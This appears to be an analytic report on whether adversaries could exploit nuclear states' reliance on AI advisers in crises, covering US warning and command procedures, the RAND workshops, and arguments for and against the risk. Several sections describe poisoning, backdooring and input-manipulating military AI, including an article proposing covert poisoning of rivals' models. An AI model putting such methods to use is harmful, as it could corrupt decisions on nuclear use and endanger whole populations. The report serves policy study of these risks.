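# Exploiting a Rival's Reliance on AI Advisers in Nuclear Crisis Decisions

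## How leaders decide in a nuclear crisis and where AI advice enters

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for the analysis, warning and planning that inform national leaders in a crisis, including leaders who command nuclear weapons. An AI adviser is any AI system whose output informs a crisis decision, such as software that classifies a possible missile launch, summarizes intelligence reports, forecasts an opponent's next move or ranks options. Some strategists fear that a stronger adversary could corrupt this advice to steer, delay or confuse a decision about nuclear use without touching a weapon or a launch code. The seriousness of the danger depends on whether an attacker could reach these systems, whether leaders and their staffs follow the advice, and whether the attacker could control what happened next. Those questions depend on how leaders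 make nuclear decisions in practice. This section describes the American procedure because the United States has published a good deal about it.

### Deterrence, command and control

Nuclear deterrence works by convincing a possible attacker that an attack would bring it more harm than gain. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States held a clear lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that as the lead shrank, planners began to weigh the advantages of striking first, and states turned to a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. From the early 1960s neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, a condition known as mutually assured destruction. Submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers are the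 forces most likely to survive a first strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general who headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a state would have more reason to shoot first in a crisis if it lost confidence that these forces could stay hidden.

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack deter only if someone with authority can learn of the attack, decide what to do and get an order through. US policy therefore treats the deterrent as only as effective as the command network behind it, a principle that appears in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*.

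Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces by those entitled to order their use, which in the United States means the President. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the equipment, software and links used to exercise that authority. American NC3 comprises perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon is replacing many of them, and the Congressional Budget Office has estimated that sustaining and modernising NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, has been the single operational commander for NC3 since 2018.

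US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions:

- Force management: the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces.
- Planning: the development and revision of plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: the collection, assessment and circulation of information on forces, possible targets and events around the world.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that surround a decision on nuclear use.
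- Force direction: the carrying out of decisions to launch, to stop, or to disable or destroy weapons.

Advice to leaders comes from planning, situation monitoring and decision-making. AI can also serve nuclear forces without advising any leader. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August 2026 that the US Air Force wants AI to help with the missiles' maintenance data, which is now spread across some 60 disconnected systems. That is force management, and a fault there would be a different kind of problem from bad advice to a leader.

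### From sensor to order

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after ignition, and within minutes ground radars at sites such as Cape Cod and Greenland begin to track the missile. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, reconstructs the next steps from a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Newer procedures may have replaced parts of it, though Hayes considers the basic design unchanged.

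The instruction separates three tasks. Detection means distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means using features such as location and heading to judge whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres by computer link or voice. STRATCOM also accepted in the instruction that its operators could adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero.

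The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system then combines data from satellites, radars and detectors of nuclear explosions so that officers can judge whether an attack is under way. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace defence command, makes that judgement and validates the warning for both governments.

The main safeguard at this stage is independent confirmation, which means that a second source without the first one's weaknesses must support a warning. American officers call their version dual phenomenology. It uses two sensors that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. Sunlight can trigger a false warning from an infrared sensor, but it leaves no track on radar. A dead rocket body can trigger a false launch report from a radar station, as one did in October 1979 when it was about to fall out of orbit, but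 it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

If the data still look threatening, the command posts confer. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, described the three levels of conference at the time. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate a signal. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 over possible threats to North America. A threat assessment conference brought in senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and four had been held in 1979 and 1980. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, but none had ever been held.

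One of the four conferences followed the launch of Soviet missiles from near the Kuril Islands in March 1980. The possible impact areas projected for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The White House memorandum *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that the conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

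On June 3, displays at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater traced the alarm to a faulty chip in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. The chip had randomly inserted the digit 2 into missile counts that should have read zero. Officers recognized the error within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different figures.

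The 1980 fault arose after the sensors, in the processed output, and the officers caught it partly because they could compare that output with direct feeds from the satellites and some of the radars. Software that fuses and interprets sensor data also sits between the sensors and the people. Having two kinds of sensor protects against a mistake in that software only if someone can still view the data from each kind separately.

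When a warning passes all these checks, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders. They describe and assess the possible attack and explain the options. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, the President can choose from prepared war plans, reportedly carried in the satchel that goes everywhere with the President, or ask STRATCOM for an alternative if there is time. The President then confirms their identity with a personal code and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, which carries it out. The President does not need the advisers' agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, although questions about its legality may lead to consultation and changes.

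Time is short in the worst case. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that detection, conferencing and the mechanics of launch would leave the President less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

Many nuclear decisions would allow more time. Submarines can survive an attack, so a President may wait, and a war that began with conventional weapons could give leaders days or weeks to deliberate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) considered a major conventional war the most likely way for nuclear use to come about. In such a war, the important advice would be about the opponent's intentions and force movements. No instrument can confirm a judgement about intentions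 the way radar can confirm a satellite's report of a launch.

### Where an AI adviser can enter

Three points in this process are open to AI: warning analysis, the preparation of intelligence summaries, and decision support.

In warning analysis, software turns raw sensor data into missile tracks, classifications and alerts, perhaps with a confidence score. This output goes to watch officers and then to the commander who must validate the warning. A President would normally hear the officers' assessment without seeing the software's output. Much of the interest in using AI here is in preventing false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Agahi adds that AI could compare a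 suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor from odd patterns in its readings.

Intelligence summaries draw on a wider and messier range of sources, such as satellite imagery, video, written reports and news. An AI adviser uses them to describe what an opponent's forces are doing or forecast what they will do. Intelligence analysts and military staffs read its output first and then write their own assessments for leaders, who may not be able to tell that AI was involved. Shanahan is particularly concerned about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because their output can enter a broader assessment and then nuclear planning, sometimes with no mention that a model was used. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any such use in work that supports nuclear options.

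A decision-support system would do some of the work of a leader's staff. McDonnell and colleagues describe tasks ranging from sorting data and flagging patterns to developing options and answering questions. Planners and commanders would read its output first, including those at STRATCOM, who brief the President in the emergency conference. In one possible failure that McDonnell and colleagues describe, headquarters loses contact with several early-warning sensors because of a technical fault, the software flags the silence as a probable attack, and a leader escalates.

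Errors can also spread from one of these points to another. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe warning, decision support and targeting as one continuous cycle in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology. A detected launch becomes part of the information commanders use to compare courses of action, and that information in turn changes the priority of targets. Whoever corrupted the warning would therefore affect the options commanders consider.

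An attacker might try to manipulate an AI adviser in several ways. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the data a model learns from or consults, so that its later output is wrong in a chosen way. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a particular trigger appears. In input manipulation, the attacker deceives a sound model by feeding it false or specially crafted data while it is in use.

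### Nuclear systems and the tools that feed them

Most military AI now in use supports conventional operations and intelligence, and little of it belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But the two areas overlap because many sensors, networks and command posts serve both nuclear and conventional missions, which specialists call entanglement.

The United States runs a separate missile warning system for commanders in regions such as the Middle East, where a short-range missile may land within minutes. Hayes reports that these commanders deliberately accept more false alarms in exchange for speed, while the strategic system, which informs nuclear decisions, must be close to free of error. Both systems use the same infrared satellites, and a fault in a shared sensor or ground station could affect both. The Pentagon also plans to link conventional and nuclear systems more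 closely. Its Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy aims to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space, with AI to organise and analyse the incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

A tool can therefore shape a nuclear decision without anyone having classified it as a nuclear system. Shanahan thinks leaders may not know that AI has influenced the information they are given. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, but that promise does not by itself settle what may inform the decision.

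### Adoption by late 2026

Computers have helped the United States watch for nuclear attack since the late 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment network began to correlate radar tracks of incoming bombers and direct interceptors towards them. Agahi wrote in November 2026 that early-warning systems are still semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking while human operators interpret.

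STRATCOM has said openly that it wants to use more AI. Its 2025 statement to Congress was the first to include a section on AI and NC3, and General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, called AI central to modernisation. Cotton said the command planned to use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. In September 2025 Shanahan knew of no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal NC2 procedures, but he thought AI would almost certainly enter neighbouring systems.

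In June 2026, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that integrating AI into nuclear systems was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work had not stopped, and they mentioned AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. The same month, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

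Others think nuclear integration has gone further. Saltini and colleagues judged in 2025 that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 was very probably under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had begun working with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This is weak evidence, since the laboratories research weapons and do not operate the warning system or brief the President. In June 2026, Daniel Boguslaw argued in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* that AI was entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what to disable beforehand, an approach the military calls "left of launch". He drew on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements. Boguslaw and the Pentagon-watchers Scharre and Depp may all be right, because tracking an enemy's launchers before they fire is intelligence work, where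 AI can advance quickly even if it has yet to enter NC3.

A project from September 2026 lies close to the boundary. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software would fuse radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and issue alerts with confidence scores. The Pentagon wanted results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst for review, to a person supervising an automated process, or directly into an automated one. This was a request for proposals, so no such system was yet in service, and the software was meant for missile defence, not for decisions about nuclear retaliation. But some radars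 serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, and a single piece of software would process both sensor data and intelligence reports. It is not publicly known whether its alerts would reach the people who assess a nuclear attack.

McDonnell and colleagues studied Russia and China using open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin, and finished their research in early 2022. Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, had long studied or used automation in early warning, missile defence and command. Its defence ministry was pursuing AI for the same fields, partly because it feared that better American capabilities would endanger its second-strike forces. Russian military writers insisted on keeping humans in the loop for nuclear operations and worried that an adversary could gain access through AI systems. Questions remained about Perimetr, a retaliatory system that reportedly allows for some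 automated operation.

McDonnell and colleagues could say less about China, because authoritative Chinese sources contained very little on AI in the country's own nuclear operations. The government had set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the armed forces expected AI to dominate future war. McDonnell and colleagues thought China would likely at least consider a wide range of nuclear uses, but they inferred this from its general enthusiasm for AI and its wish not to fall behind. Saltini and colleagues add that China could adopt AI in its NC3 quickly because the system is simpler than America's and is not burdened with Cold War equipment.

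McDonnell and colleagues left the other nuclear-armed states out of their risk analysis, so their findings don't show how far Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea have adopted AI. Command arrangements differ considerably among these countries. India has a political council under the prime minister, supported by an executive council. Pakistan's prime minister heads its National Command Authority, whose Strategic Plans Division runs nuclear affairs. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre and have less infrastructure than the United States or Russia, which raises the concern that a single failure could disable the whole system. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* reports that participants in a 2019 workshop found North Korea's system hard for outsiders to assess.

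## The case that AI advisers give a stronger adversary an opening

The idea that an enemy could attack a nuclear state by corrupting its AI advice predates today's chatbots. Geist and Lohn (2018) set it out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The paper grew out of three workshops on how AI might steady or upset the nuclear balance by 2040.

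### The RAND workshops

Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met for a workshop in Santa Monica on May 1, 2017, and worked through imagined crises to find uses of AI that might tempt a nuclear state. In one, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to persuade India to withdraw an invading force. A second workshop, in San Francisco on May 25, had 19 participants, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. The third, in Arlington, Virginia, on June 9, had 15, including officials from the Army, the State Department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. This group discussed what governments could do about the problems the earlier groups had raised.

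The San Francisco group considered an AI that advised leaders on escalation but had no connection to the launchers. Some participants thought only humans should handle such questions, while others called that unrealistic. Younger participants seemed more comfortable with an AI adviser, though Geist and Lohn offered this only as an anecdote.

Geist and Lohn expected leaders to use AI advisers for at least some parts of the decision. DeepMind's AlphaGo program had recently beaten the world champion at Go, and they thought that by 2040 an AI might play stages of a military wargame better than any human. Commanders who had seen it do so would probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. Geist and Lohn worried that this trust might be unjustified, because success at routine tasks is little evidence of how an AI would perform in a nuclear war.

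They sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. The Complacents thought that an AI able to upset the nuclear balance was too hard to build. It would have too little data and too many decoys to see through. They also thought that judging when to escalate was such a broad problem that a machine could not beat people at it without beating them at nearly everything. The Alarmists thought AI might manage some of these tasks but wanted it kept out of every aspect of nuclear war. A few had worked on earlier algorithms with related aims and remembered how poorly those had performed.

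The Subversionists focused on an enemy's ability to trick the AI, and their conclusions could be hopeful or gloomy. A state that could reliably fool a rival's software for finding missile launchers would regain confidence in its second-strike forces, a possibility Geist later pursued in a book. But a state might decide a first strike was worth attempting if it believed it could fool a rival's warning software.

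The workshops collected the opinions of a few dozen invited people. Geist and Lohn suspected that the Complacents were underrepresented because the AI engineers who came were more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. The paper's lasting value is its account of how subversion would work.

### How an enemy could subvert an adviser

Nuclear advice differs from most jobs people give to AI in two ways. First, there has never been a nuclear exchange, so developers have no real examples to train on and must use simulations and exercises. Second, a capable opponent gains if the system gives bad advice in a crisis, whereas everyone involved in a navigation app wants it to find the right road.

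The first of three methods Geist and Lohn described is ordinary hacking. An intruder could alter data before it reaches the AI. They could also alter the AI's output before it reaches the screen, so the officer would read a different conclusion from the sound one the AI had reached.

The second is data poisoning. An insider or a hacker could swap the data, or an enemy could plant false examples in public sources that developers use. An enemy could also create a false precedent through its own conduct, for example by moving its missile units the same way during every exercise for years so that a model learns to treat the pattern as harmless.

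The third is input manipulation. Researchers had already made software put images in whatever category they chose by changing the images too slightly for people to notice. An enemy trying this on an AI nuclear adviser might have to move forces in a particular pattern or issue statements in a particular order. Geist and Lohn conceded that this would be harder than altering pixels, because the range of inputs and possible conclusions is much less clear. But the attacker would not need access to the system, so even a well-protected one could be vulnerable.

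Geist and Lohn's most worrying example combines this kind of deception with a first strike. An attacker becomes convinced that the victim's AI will classify a particular set of launches and trajectories as safe, and it fires while the AI is reporting no threat. This could end in nuclear war even if the attacker is wrong, because it only has to believe strongly enough that the trick will work. Testing could reduce the danger, but testers would have to imagine every attack an enemy might devise. Geist and Lohn called this an impossibly tall order, though one that every military system faces.

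*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cited data poisoning as one reason machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and predicted that cautious government bureaucracies would be slow to adopt it for such work. Human control is a sensible safeguard against a machine launching by mistake, but it helps less with an AI adviser, because the attacker hopes to mislead the person in control.

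### The premises of the argument

Geist and Lohn did not lay out their reasoning as a formal argument, but the case for an exploitable opening depends on five premises:

1. Leaders, or the staffs who brief them, rely on an AI adviser.
2. An adversary can corrupt its advice.
3. Nobody notices the corruption in time.
4. The corrupted advice changes the decision.
5. The change serves the attacker.

An attack meant to mislead a leader in secret needs all five conditions to hold. If each had a 50 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about 3 per cent of the time. Those are low odds for an attacker to plan around, but high enough to worry anyone trying to prevent a nuclear war.

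For a state to rely on AI, an analyst only has to accept an AI-written summary and pass it to superiors, which is the danger Shanahan fears.

The easier AI is to manipulate, the less reason governments have to rely on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that people will not hand nuclear decisions to AI for this reason, since a system fit for the task would have to withstand enemies who manipulate its inputs. But governments may well set a lower standard for advice than for decisions, and they may adopt a tool before they understand its faults. The RAND participants thought the riskiest period would come just after AI acquired a new ability, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. McDonnell and colleagues listed enemy action against AI systems separately from the risks of human trust in AI, unskilled operators and fading human skills, but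 an adversary would gain an opening only if both kinds of failure occurred at once.

The evidence that Geist and Lohn had in 2018 was mainly about corruption of AI systems. Laboratory experiments had shown that a little effort could badly mislead machine-learning systems, and researchers have since run many more experiments on poisoning. These show what is possible in a laboratory, but a military system behind guarded networks may be harder to reach. Geist and Lohn's claim about reliance was a forecast. Only studies of people working with such tools can show whether users accept the output and whether bad advice changes their decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) reported a sign against the forecast, which was that participants in a tabletop exercise discounted information from AI decision-support tools.

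The chance that anyone would notice the corruption depends on the checks around the particular system, especially independent confirmation. The premise that the change would serve the attacker is the hardest to support, because it requires predicting how frightened people would behave in a crisis that has no close precedent. Secrecy makes this premise even harder to support, because a state that has quietly compromised its rival's systems cannot announce it to make the rival back down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the victim might then enter a confrontation unaware of its weakness, and that both sides could go to war expecting to do well.

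### What an attacker might want

Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations at American University, told Coda Story that a hacker may want to leave a system running and feed it unreliable data. The hacker's aim could be to falsely reassure the rival, delay its decisions, make it distrust true warnings, or set off a false alarm.

False reassurance means persuading the victim that a real attack is harmless or is not happening. In the last minutes before impact, this would require the AI to misread missiles in flight. In a slower crisis, an intelligence summary might describe preparations for war as an exercise. This aim offers the attacker the most, because a leader who sees no attack gives no order to retaliate, and missiles in silos and bombers on runways may be destroyed before the leader learns the truth. It would be most dangerous to a country that plans to launch before enemy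 warheads land. Geist and Lohn thought in 2018 that Russia was moving toward such a plan, as its leaders lost confidence that their mobile missiles would survive an American strike. A country with submarines safely at sea could still retaliate after discovering the deception.

Contradictory advice could produce delay. One system might report an attack while another indicated a faulty sensor, or the ranking of options might change with each update. A President could lose much of the few minutes available to an argument over which system was right. Delay helps an attacker only if it can use the extra time. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that a cyberattack might slow a state's response long enough for the attacker to track its submarines and mobile launchers. He was talking about attacks on command networks, but a delay caused by confusing the advisers would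 be just as useful to an attacker, provided it could find the submarines.

An attacker could also try to make leaders doubt true warnings, by causing a series of false alerts or letting the victim discover that someone had tampered with the data. The Institute for Security and Technology study refers to a "liar's dividend" for attackers who poison data, and says it could lead to paralysis or unintended escalation. This attack doesn't depend on the third premise, because it works better if the victim suspects corruption. It is the easiest of the four to achieve, since the attacker only has to discredit the adviser's answer, not choose it. Leaders who distrust the AI may hesitate over a real attack, which would help the attacker escape retaliation. They may also go back to radar tracks and human analysts, and be no worse off than before they had the AI. Or they may protect themselves in a more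 dangerous way. Winter-Levy mentioned that states afraid of interference with their command systems might authorize lower-ranking officers to launch, which would make retaliation more certain and accidents more likely.

A false alarm makes the victim believe that an attack is coming. It cannot help an attacker escape retaliation, because it invites retaliation for an attack that never happened. A rival that wanted to survive would have little reason to cause one, except perhaps a small one meant to discredit later warnings, and existing warning systems already produce false signals without enemy interference. Outsiders who want two nuclear states to fight have a clearer motive. Strategists call a war provoked this way a catalytic war. James Johnson, who wrote *AI and the Bomb*, has revived the idea for the age of AI, and NTI's *Risky Business* describes his concern that non-state groups could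 use AI to spread false information or damage early-warning systems.

There have been two minor incidents of this sort. Johnson recalls in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that in 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported an Israeli threat to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. In May 2025, after Indian strikes on Pakistan, people circulated AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, along with fabricated satellite pictures of wrecked airfields. An article from the US Irregular Warfare Center says the clips spread faster than intelligence services could check them, and argues that such material can do harm without being believed if it makes caution look weak. Neither episode involved an AI adviser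 or led to a nuclear attack, but in 2016 a minister did respond publicly to an unverified claim.

### What a lead in AI would add

Much of the RAND argument applies to any determined enemy. A country with poor AI can still bribe an engineer or move its troops in a misleading pattern. A lead in AI could make such attacks more reliable in three ways.

To steer a rival's AI adviser toward a chosen conclusion, an attacker has to know roughly how it responds to different inputs, and a stronger attacker could model this better. It could train a stand-in on stolen or public information and try thousands of deceptions on it. It could also model the people who read the advice. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "virtual Bismarck", a highly skilled strategic adviser. Such a system might help an attacker choose a false report that a particular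 leader would find plausible. The rival's secrecy limits all of this. Winter-Levy noted that attackers cannot test malware on real nuclear networks without seeming to begin an attack, so they have to use replicas that are only as good as their intelligence about those networks. The same limit applies to replicas of an AI adviser.

A stronger adversary would also make better forgeries. Johnson, as Coda Story reported, has warned that realistic synthetic data could make it hard for image-reading software to tell when an attack is under way. Project Maven, the Pentagon program for analysing imagery and video, is one possible target. Better AI could also forge pictures, intercepted messages and news reports that all support the same false story. The agreement between these sources would then falsely reassure an analyst. Forging a radar track and an infrared signature together is much harder,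 so this advantage matters more for intelligence summaries than for missile warning.

The stronger adversary's last advantage is a greater ability to break into its rival's systems. Rendall and colleagues call AI a potent tool for undermining cyber defences and a possible new threat to command and control, though they accept that it could also improve defence. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Amodei argues that a country can defend itself only with AI comparable to the attacker's. If he is right, the size of the lead matters more than the technology, and a weaker state could not make up for that lead with careful procedures alone. Analog backups and separate sensors are a reason to doubt this, because they do not depend on having the better AI.

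### What writers on AGI and deterrence say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as capable humans. Several writers have asked whether the first country to build AGI, or superintelligence, which is more capable still, could defeat another country's nuclear deterrent. Most focus on destroying weapons or disrupting networks and say little or nothing about advice.

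Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that a superintelligent power could find submarines with better sensors, sabotage nuclear forces with tiny drones, and build missile defences too dense to penetrate. The essay also mentions hacking, but as a way to cripple an enemy's forces. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AGI would make arsenals easy to disable, because the weapons are simple, scattered and not networked. They consider one weak point, the systems that transmit launch orders. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most likely way for AI to affect command and control, and mentions disabling early warning and interrupting orders. A paper on international security hosted by OpenAI examines advances in submarine detection and explicitly excludes AI's effect on human perception and trust.

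Two other works come closer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a "fog of war machine" among possible superweapons, meaning AI that hides a state's intentions or capabilities behind elaborate deceptions. The paper gives this one sentence, and the target is a rival's general awareness of events. Amodei names submarine detection, cyberattacks on warning satellites, and influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure. The influence operations would manipulate people directly rather than through an AI adviser. He adds in a note that nuclear-armed democracies should strengthen their deterrents, but that nobody knows which defences would work against very powerful AI.

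Rendall and colleagues write that frontier AI systems have proved open to manipulation by adversaries, and that decision-makers who fail to see this may rely too heavily on AI's judgement in a crisis. Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had made a similar point the year before in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), citing Geist and Lohn on the danger that an enemy could subvert military decisions involving AI. In both papers the point takes up only a few lines of a longer case against racing to build AGI. They support it with Johnson's book, the RAND paper and research on tricking language models, none of which tested a nuclear adviser. AGI writers have therefore borrowed the claim from nuclear specialists more than they have developed it.

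### A proposal to poison rivals' military AI

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued that the United States should covertly corrupt the data behind Chinese and Russian military AI. His proposal concerns reconnaissance, targeting and operational planning. A poisoned model might, for example, fail to recognise American vehicles.

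Conti thinks recruiting an engineer on the adversary's side would be the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. Agents might instead gain access to a laboratory, a contractor or a store of training data. He favours backdoors and small distortions that accumulate, because both would be hard to detect.

Conti proposes Title 50 of the US Code as the legal basis. It covers covert action, meaning efforts to influence conditions abroad while concealing the American role. The President would have to approve the operation in a formal finding and notify Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead, and the Defense Department could help under its own manual and Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence work. Conti argues that this would allow poisoning in peacetime. He would use the principles of the law of armed conflict as a guide, though he does not claim that the law binds such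 operations outside a war. For example, he would choose military targets and design triggers that work only in defined military situations.

The Lieber Institute article describes several limits to poisoning a rival's AI systems. China and Russia are developing ways to validate their data and detect odd behaviour in their models. They could also poison American systems in return, and the United States is exposed because it uses open, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. The attacker also could not count on a particular mistake, because poisoning may only make errors more likely. Conti still thinks poisoning would be worthwhile, because an enemy that distrusts its AI may hesitate, fall back on slower human judgement or suffer "strategic paralysis". Causing this delay and distrust does not require the attacker to control what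 the AI concludes.

The article is a proposal, not evidence that any government has done this. It never discusses nuclear weapons, but Conti includes command-and-control systems among the legitimate targets without distinguishing nuclear ones. Where conventional and nuclear forces share sensors and command posts, an operation meant to disrupt an army's targeting software could also corrupt the information that country's leaders have about a nuclear threat.

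## The case that the opening is small or helps both sides

Several writers doubt that attacks on AI advice would achieve much or favour the stronger side. Some think AI will help states hide their weapons more than it helps rivals find them. Others argue that retaliation does not depend on any one adviser, or that states with secure arsenals will keep AI away from the most dangerous jobs. Another argument is that good AI advice would prevent human mistakes, so refusing it is also risky. These arguments are independent of one another.

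### Deception favours the side that hides

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND workshop paper, developed its idea of fooling a rival's search software in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI could greatly change deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces easy to find.

Military planners have long hoped for the opposite. In *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of the book, the Stanford scholar Herbert Lin recalls a 1996 prediction by the US Air Force's chief of staff that early in the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface.

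Geist instead expects "fog-of-war machines," automated systems that plan deceptions to keep an opponent from making sense of its sensor data. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) described how one might work, starting from generative adversarial networks, which train one program to make fakes and another to spot them, with each improving from the other's results. The technique can produce convincing photographs of people who do not exist, and they thought it could also produce convincing sensor signatures of military targets.

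A state could also simply try to confuse its rival. It could use decoys, fake radio traffic and careful placement of real equipment to produce data that neither software nor human analysts could interpret. It could even add signs of forgery to its genuine signals, because software that detects fakes needs reliable examples of the real thing. Geist calls this "engineered multistability". Another review of the book, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains the term as a situation with several reasonable interpretations, none of which the observer can quickly confirm or rule out. Geist expects these methods to bring about a "deception-dominant" world.

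The hiding side has the advantage because it has complete data on its own forces and can test decoys against an imitation of the rival's search software. The searching side has to build its search software from noisy, incomplete and possibly false observations.

More sensors would not necessarily help, and Lin draws two reasons from the book. First, anyone with unreliable data needs a theory about which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply one. Second, each new observation has to fit with all the others, and the computing needed can grow faster than anyone can add computers. If one satellite pass detects ten similar trucks and the next also detects ten, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them. With twenty trucks, there are about 2.4 quintillion. Software can find the best match between two passes without trying every pairing, but once three or more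 passes have to fit together, no known method is fast in every case, and an answer that arrives after the trucks have moved is useless for a strike.

This could protect a weaker state because a disarming strike has to destroy almost all of its nuclear weapons at once. The attacker would need AI to locate the launchers, so the stronger state would be the one relying on an AI adviser. The weaker state would only have to leave some doubt about the adviser's answer. It could also create doubt about the attacker's missile defences. Sam Winter-Levy, the researcher who discussed cyberattacks on command networks, suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that America's rivals might distort their own missile tests to poison the data used to train US defences.

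Lin sees two ways around the computing problem. The theory shows only that the worst cases are intractable, and a commander may never face one. For some problems, software can also find an approximate answer guaranteed to be within, say, a factor of two of the best one. However, an opponent who wants to hide will try to create the hard cases. The guarantee also fails if the assumptions behind it are wrong, and Geist and Blumenthal expected deceivers to exploit those assumptions.

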